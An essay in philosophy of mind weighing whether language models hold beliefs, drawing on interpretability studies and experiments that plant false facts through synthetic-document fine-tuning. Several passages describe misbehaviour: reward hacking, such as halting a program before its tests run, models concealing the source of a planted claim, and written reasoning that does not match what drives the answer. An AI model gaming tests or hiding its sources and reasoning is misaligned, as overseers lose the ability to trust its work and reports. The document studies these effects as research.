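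Hedges are open to the same suspicion. A model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer hasn't expressed doubt about any particular one. In Moon's study, models were only about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. But in Smolin and Wilder's study, the strongest models stated probabilities that predicted their decisions well.

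Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for an inner cause of abstention. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. A model's confidence in its first answer predicted whether it would later abstain far better than other factors, such as how much relevant information about the question was available. The researchers then altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 questions where the preference was weak. This gave a direction *v*, which they added to the activations *r* on new questions:

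*r*′ = *r* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the change. Pushing the activations towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more.

This connects an inner state to a decision, so it provides some of the evidence needed to address Keeling and Street's doubts about measuring credence. But the two sets of questions also differed in how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining. The direction might therefore partly represent a leaning towards abstaining, rather than uncertainty about the answer.

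### Corrections in written reasoning

The reasoning that models write before they answer often includes remarks like "Wait, that can't be right". This looks like doubt, but the text may not match the process that produces the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) notes that visible reasoning can omit or distort information that influenced the answer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) adds that the written reasoning of larger models can be less faithful than that of smaller ones, although written reasoning does sometimes contribute to the answer.

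In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, with their activations. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning, and used another model to detect whether the text up to that point had reached an answer. On fairly easy questions, which mostly required recalling facts, the probes could predict the answer long before the second model could detect one in the text. On hard science questions, the probes and the second model improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

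One easy question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. By contrast, on a question about Python, the model at first favoured an answer that was correct only for an older version of the language. The probe's prediction changed when the model's text mentioned the difference between versions.

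Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence was high throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. They conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. But the difference is only about twofold, so a "wait" in the text is a weak sign of doubt by itself. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the probe's reading had shifted, while GPT-OSS tended to write the reconsideration before the shift. Writing it first doesn't necessarily make the doubt fake, because people sometimes talk themselves into a doubt by saying it aloud.

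For Peirce, what a model does next would be better evidence. Suppose a software agent gains 1 point for correctly diagnosing a fault and loses 3 for a wrong diagnosis, and can give up 0.2 points to run a completely reliable test first. If its credence in its diagnosis is *p*, it can expect 4*p* − 3 points from reporting at once and 0.8 from testing first, so it should test whenever *p* is below 0.95. An agent that tested when its credence was 0.6 but not when it was 0.99 would be showing doubt in Peirce's practical sense, even if it never wrote "wait". If it wrote "I'm not sure about this" but reported the diagnosis anyway, it would be more like the student crossing the bridge.

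## Whether imposed objectives rule out belief

A software agent that orders a test when it is unsure of its diagnosis behaves sensibly, but somebody else decided that a correct diagnosis was worth 1 point. Developers likewise choose what a language model's training rewards, and users choose most of its tasks. A sceptic might conclude that such a system only does what other people made it do and has no beliefs of its own.

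This objection combines two complaints. The first is that training aims at something other than truth, such as predicting text, so the states it produces are not attempts to get the world right. The second is that goals and convictions that someone else installed don't belong to the system that has them. Neither complaint implies the other, since a father could force his daughter to care only about truth, and a free adult could decide to trust whatever comforts her.

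### What it means for belief to aim at truth

Williams's claim that belief aims at truth is a metaphor, since a belief doesn't aim the way an archer does. Ralph Wedgwood explains it as a standard of correctness under which a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman explains the metaphor of belief's aim by how beliefs work. A child pretending that a cardboard box is a boat treats it as a boat for a while, and so might someone on a beach who mistakes a floating box for a boat. For Velleman, the second person differs because some mechanism in her mind works to keep her attitude in line with the truth, so a closer look will change it. That mechanism may be her own intention to find out the truth, or a part of her mind that works without her noticing.

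Wedgwood's standard can apply to a state regardless of how it was produced. The complaint about truth is more serious on Velleman's account, because it suggests that nothing in a language model keeps its states in line with the truth.

### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make a complaint of this kind in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A job applicant who praises a company's proud history without knowing anything about it is bullshitting, even if the praise turns out to be true.

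Hicks, Humphries and Slater call bullshit "hard" when the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing, and "soft" when he doesn't. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write humanlike text rather than to describe the world. They object to calling its errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests the program usually perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

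Even if sceptics are right about what ChatGPT writes, it doesn't follow that ChatGPT has no beliefs. The job applicant, for example, still believes that he is in an interview. Sceptics also have to claim that truth plays no part in shaping a model's inner states, and the mathematics of training gives this claim some support.

Suppose that a writer is about to either repeat a popular mistake or state the truth, and that 70% of texts at this point repeat the mistake. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3 has an average loss of

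−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 and the mistake 0.01 does far worse:

−0.7 ln 0.01 − 0.3 ln 0.99 ≈ 3.23

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so pre-training pushes the model to repeat the mistake as often as people do. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found a similar effect in 2021, when they asked models 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Most of those models lacked the post-training that chatbots now receive.

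But the calculation assumes the model can't distinguish between kinds of text. Suppose the 30% of texts that state the truth all come from careful reference books, and the earlier words show which kind of text this is. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to whatever the writer of that kind of text would put has a loss of only about 0.01. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for distinguishing writers who tend to be right from those who don't. For a few famous misconceptions, the model could memorise what each kind of writer says. On an unfamiliar topic, though, predicting what a careful writer would put often means working out what is true.

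Some text also closely reflects facts about the world. High tide usually comes about 50 minutes later each day because the moon moves, so a model that accounts for the moon's motion can predict the next entry in a tide table better than one that relies only on how common each number is. When people make mistakes independently, their wrong answers vary. If 40% of pupils work out that 17 × 24 is 408 and the rest give dozens of different wrong answers, 408 is still the best single prediction. If most pupils made the same mistake, their wrong answer would be the better prediction.

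Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. But they compare training to natural selection, which selects for reproduction rather than truth and can even favour error. In the 1950s John Garcia and colleagues gave rats sweetened water while exposing them to radiation that made them ill. Afterwards the rats avoided sweetened water, although it was harmless. The philosopher Stephen Stich argues that jumping to such conclusions can help an animal survive even if most of them are false, because missing a meal does less harm than eating poison. People have beliefs even though their brains evolved under pressures like this.

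The sceptic can answer that mistakes about food and predators are often fatal, whereas a model loses nothing by repeating a falsehood from its training text. Post-training reduces this difference. Developers reward models for solving maths problems correctly and for writing code that passes its tests, although they sometimes also reward them for agreeing with the user. So if Velleman is right, a model may have beliefs about subjects on which training or conversation keeps its states in line with the truth, but little more than habits of speech about other subjects.

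### Dennett's robot

The complaint about ownership would apply even to a machine that tracked the truth perfectly for somebody else's purposes. Dennett (1988) answers it in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* with a story about a person who wants to see the 25th century. The person can live that long only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and can't count on distant descendants to look after the capsule. It could stay in one place with a good supply of energy, but someone might build a motorway there. So the sleeper designs a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger.

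Nobody will be awake to give the robot orders, so it has to make its own plans. Other people may have built robots for the same reason, and it will have to compete with those robots for fuel or judge when to cooperate. It will adopt goals that its owner never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

If a machine's purposes always belong to its maker, then this robot never really plans or decides anything. Dennett replies that people are in the same position. He borrows Richard Dawkins's idea that animals are "survival machines" for their genes, and exist because bodies like theirs helped such genes to spread. If an imposed purpose means that the robot can't really plan or decide, then we can't either. Yet people plainly have purposes that conflict with the spread of their genes, as a nun does when she takes a vow of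 chastity. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

The obvious objection is that natural selection is not a designer. Genes can't plan, and nobody wanted human beings to reproduce, whereas the sleeper wanted the robot to protect the capsule. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight, but he thinks it still gives things functions. Hearts, for example, persisted because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He argues that it would be strange if our purposes were more real than the robot's only because they came from a process with no purposes.

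Two other comparisons count against the answer. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but if dogs can have beliefs, a sheepdog can believe that a lamb is behind a wall, whatever its breeders wanted. Many religious people also think that God made human beings for a purpose. If they are right, it doesn't follow that nobody has ever believed anything.

A language model is more like the sheepdog than like a machine whose every part somebody planned. Developers choose what training rewards, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, but they don't write the weights. Fred Dretske told Dennett that an artefact might acquire meanings of its own through learning, though it couldn't have them when it was first made. On his view, the fact that a model learned what it knows would count in its favour.

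### Indoctrination and manipulation

People also get convictions from others without choosing them. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a cruel dictator's son who grows up at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison or to their deaths on a whim and sees nothing wrong with it. Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She still takes him to have beliefs and desires, and the question of his responsibility arises only because he acts on them.

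Manipulation can shape a person's values much faster than an upbringing can. In a story by Alfred Mele, a university dean wants a philosopher called Beth to work as hard as her colleague Ann, so he hires brainwashers to instil Ann's values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up wanting to do philosophy at all hours, and she approves of this when she thinks it over. Mele argues that Ann holds these values autonomously but Beth does not.

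Derk Pereboom uses such cases to argue that if earlier causes determine everything people do, nobody is morally responsible. In each, a man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In one version neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment, in another they programmed him at the start of his life, and in a third his family and community trained him to be selfish. In the last, only ordinary causes determine what he does. Pereboom finds no difference that would make Plum responsible in the last case but not in the others. Frankfurt thought manipulated people can be responsible if they identify with the desires they act on. Both sides assume that Plum acts on his beliefs, and disagree about whether to blame him.

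The moment-to-moment version could cast doubt on whether Plum has beliefs if the neuroscientists went further and pressed a button to produce each of his thoughts, because none of his thoughts would then lead to another. But that connection between thoughts can also be missing when nobody interferes. A language model has it, at least in part, because what it works out early in a conversation affects what it writes later.

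Imposition is a more serious threat to a belief's justification than to its existence. Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. A woman who discovers that someone slipped her this pill should stop trusting her opinion about the battle until she has better evidence. But the pill did give her an opinion, or she would have nothing to distrust. Imposition doesn't always remove justification. A pupil whose teacher drilled him in the multiplication tables had no say in what he learned, but the tables are correct and the method is reliable, so many philosophers would call his beliefs justified.

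Autonomy depends more on whether the believer can examine what she was taught. Many philosophers of education say that indoctrination differs from ordinary teaching because the indoctrinator wants pupils to keep a belief whatever the evidence. If a cult teaches a girl that the air outside its compound is poisonous, and punishes her for asking how anyone knows, she holds that belief less autonomously than a girl who is taught about germs and allowed to look through a microscope holds hers. The first girl still believes what she was taught, which is why she stays inside. Helton would deny that she believes it if the teaching had left her unable to change her mind at all. But Helton says the same of Sheryl, whose fixed idea came from a brain lesion, so the girl's idea would fail to be a belief because it was rigid rather than because it was imposed.

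Responsibility for an imposed belief usually shifts at least partly to whoever imposed it. If the girl warns visitors not to breathe, we would blame the cult. Similarly, if developers trained a model to tell customers that a dangerous product was safe, the developers would deserve the blame whether or not the model believed the claim.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can now deliberately impose a belief on a language model and study the result. Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced the usual method, synthetic document fine-tuning, in 2025. Another model writes thousands of news reports, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. The researchers then train the target model to predict this text, as in pre-training. Afterwards the model often behaves as if it believes the claim.

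Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model merely repeats what it has read. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages for each. For comparison, they also tried asserting the claims in a persuasive prompt and editing the weights directly to change particular associations.

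One of the claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is about 350°F. To test how widely the model used such a claim, Slocum and colleagues set it tasks such as writing software for a smart oven. They also asked for estimates that depended on the claim indirectly. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they get.

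They then challenged the belief in three ways. They warned the model that its training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim was true, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the claim the way it represents truths. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate truths from falsehoods, including implanted ones.

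| Kind of claim | Example | How well such claims took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Withstood challenges, and the stricter probes missed all of them |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenges, but the stricter probes caught two of five |
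| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenges, but the stricter probes caught them |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under criticism, and the stricter probes caught them |

Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. Persuasive prompts did well on the practical tasks and the estimates, and even produced misleading readings on the ordinary probes. But prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged, while models trained on the documents often argued back, using details from the invented world. An ordinary probe can therefore give the same reading whether a model believes a claim or is only going along with it, which supports Friedman and Duede's worry about confusing belief with acceptance.

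The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This is like Schwitzgebel's cases of in-between believing. Gravity is connected to orbits, tides and much else in a model's training data, so it isn't surprising that 40,000 documents failed to dislodge the true law. A false claim about how children dream, which Slocum and colleagues also used, has far fewer connections.

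Detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise, and the stricter probes seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations that researchers can use to identify the subject. An implanted belief may leave such traces and still be a belief, just as a person can believe something about Rome and remember the one book she got it from.

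### Learning from warnings

The evidence that most favours the complaint about truth comes from *Negation Neglect* by Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026). They trained models on documents that told a false story, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that it was false. The models came to believe the story anyway, and in the large model Qwen3.5 the average belief rate for such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

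The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* gives the example of a user who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds and asks who would win a race between him and Sheeran. The models still predicted that Sheeran would win easily. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced the average belief rate only to 39.9%.

People who read such warnings attentively seldom believe the story, though Gilbert's distracted readers were influenced by details they knew to be false. When Mayne and colleagues put the same documents in a model's context instead of its training data, the model recognised that the story was false. It could respond to the warnings while reading, but they had little effect on how training changed its weights. On Velleman's account, this supports Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that models might have occurrent beliefs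 without standing ones.

### Beliefs that fail to guide later learning

A belief should also affect what someone learns from later experience. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. For instance, a model might make a program stop before any tests run, so that none can fail. Models that learn to cheat like this sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated situations. A prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this wider effect.

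Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this misconduct by implanting a belief instead. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied this opinion to related questions and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

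The method worked better for associations the model didn't already have. When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat did adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny suggest that implanting a new association is easier than overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

This is good evidence that a model can pass the usual tests of depth without the belief having all the expected effects, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the belief. A man may sincerely conclude that a little gambling is harmless and still find that it makes him secretive and dishonest. The implanted opinion was also about what is acceptable, and such opinions may be harder to implant than facts about ovens.

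### Belief on demand

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe whatever its developers told it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, placing the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. They then put a new claim in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after training on 10,000.

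The trained model invented supporting details for some claims and dismissed the truth as out of date. Sutradhar and Roger examined its activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong", and found few more when it stated the implanted claims than when it stated truths. It also distinguished real things from invented ones better than models with a single implanted claim did. But it often backed down when a user challenged it twice, and blatant falsehoods were again hard to implant.

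Claims about events after the training data ended, which had been the easiest to instil in Slocum and colleagues' study, did poorly here. The model had no other knowledge of these events, so it tended to name the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger reduced these remarks by penalising them in further training, but warn that this may have taught the model to hide its source without strengthening its belief in the claim.

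They also chose a training setting that left the model's opinions unchanged when the tag was missing. This is useful for developers but makes the result look less like belief. A person who thought New York was the capital of Canada only while being shown a card that said so would seem to be playing along. A defender could reply that the model believes it for one conversation, as an instance can hold an opinion that other instances don't share.

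### Debunking a mind by its origin

Joyce's pill gives a reason to distrust a belief about Waterloo, but some critics use a similar argument to claim that a model has no beliefs. They point out that a model learned to predict text, and conclude that it only *seems* to believe things. Cappelen and Dever call one careless version of this argument the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just linen and cotton and has no value. Similarly, a language model may do more than predict text.

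A more careful critic adds that text prediction explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that if "everything" leaves out understanding and answering questions, the critic has assumed the conclusion. The second answer is too quick, because the critic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing the word "Paris" after a question about France, and ask whether explaining it requires anything besides prediction. But the explanation would then have to cover how the model makes its predictions. Othello-GPT, for example, made its predictions partly by representing a board that its training text never mentioned.

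Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine such arguments in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), including two approaches they call the robustness strategy and the etiological strategy. The robustness strategy tries to show that a model's apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations. The etiological strategy offers a different account of what causes the behaviour. If training on human writing would make a model talk as if it had beliefs whether or not it did, its talk alone is poor evidence of belief.

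Losing evidence for a claim is different from finding evidence against it. Muddy footprints in a hallway suggest that a visitor has come in. If a child admits to making them with an old pair of boots, they no longer suggest this, but a visitor may still have come in. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise conclude that neither strategy gives a decisive case against mental states in language models. The implanting experiments also support this, since one training method produced a steady belief about a golfer and a brittle one about gravity. Both beliefs had the same origin, so their origin can't have determined how deep each one went.

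Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that people's ordinary habit of describing models as knowing, believing and wanting things is some reason to think that models do, unless there is evidence to the contrary. They limit this view to mental states that require little of whatever has them, and recommend more caution about consciousness. The source of a model's words gives more reason for doubt in that case, because the model was trained on text full of people describing what they feel.
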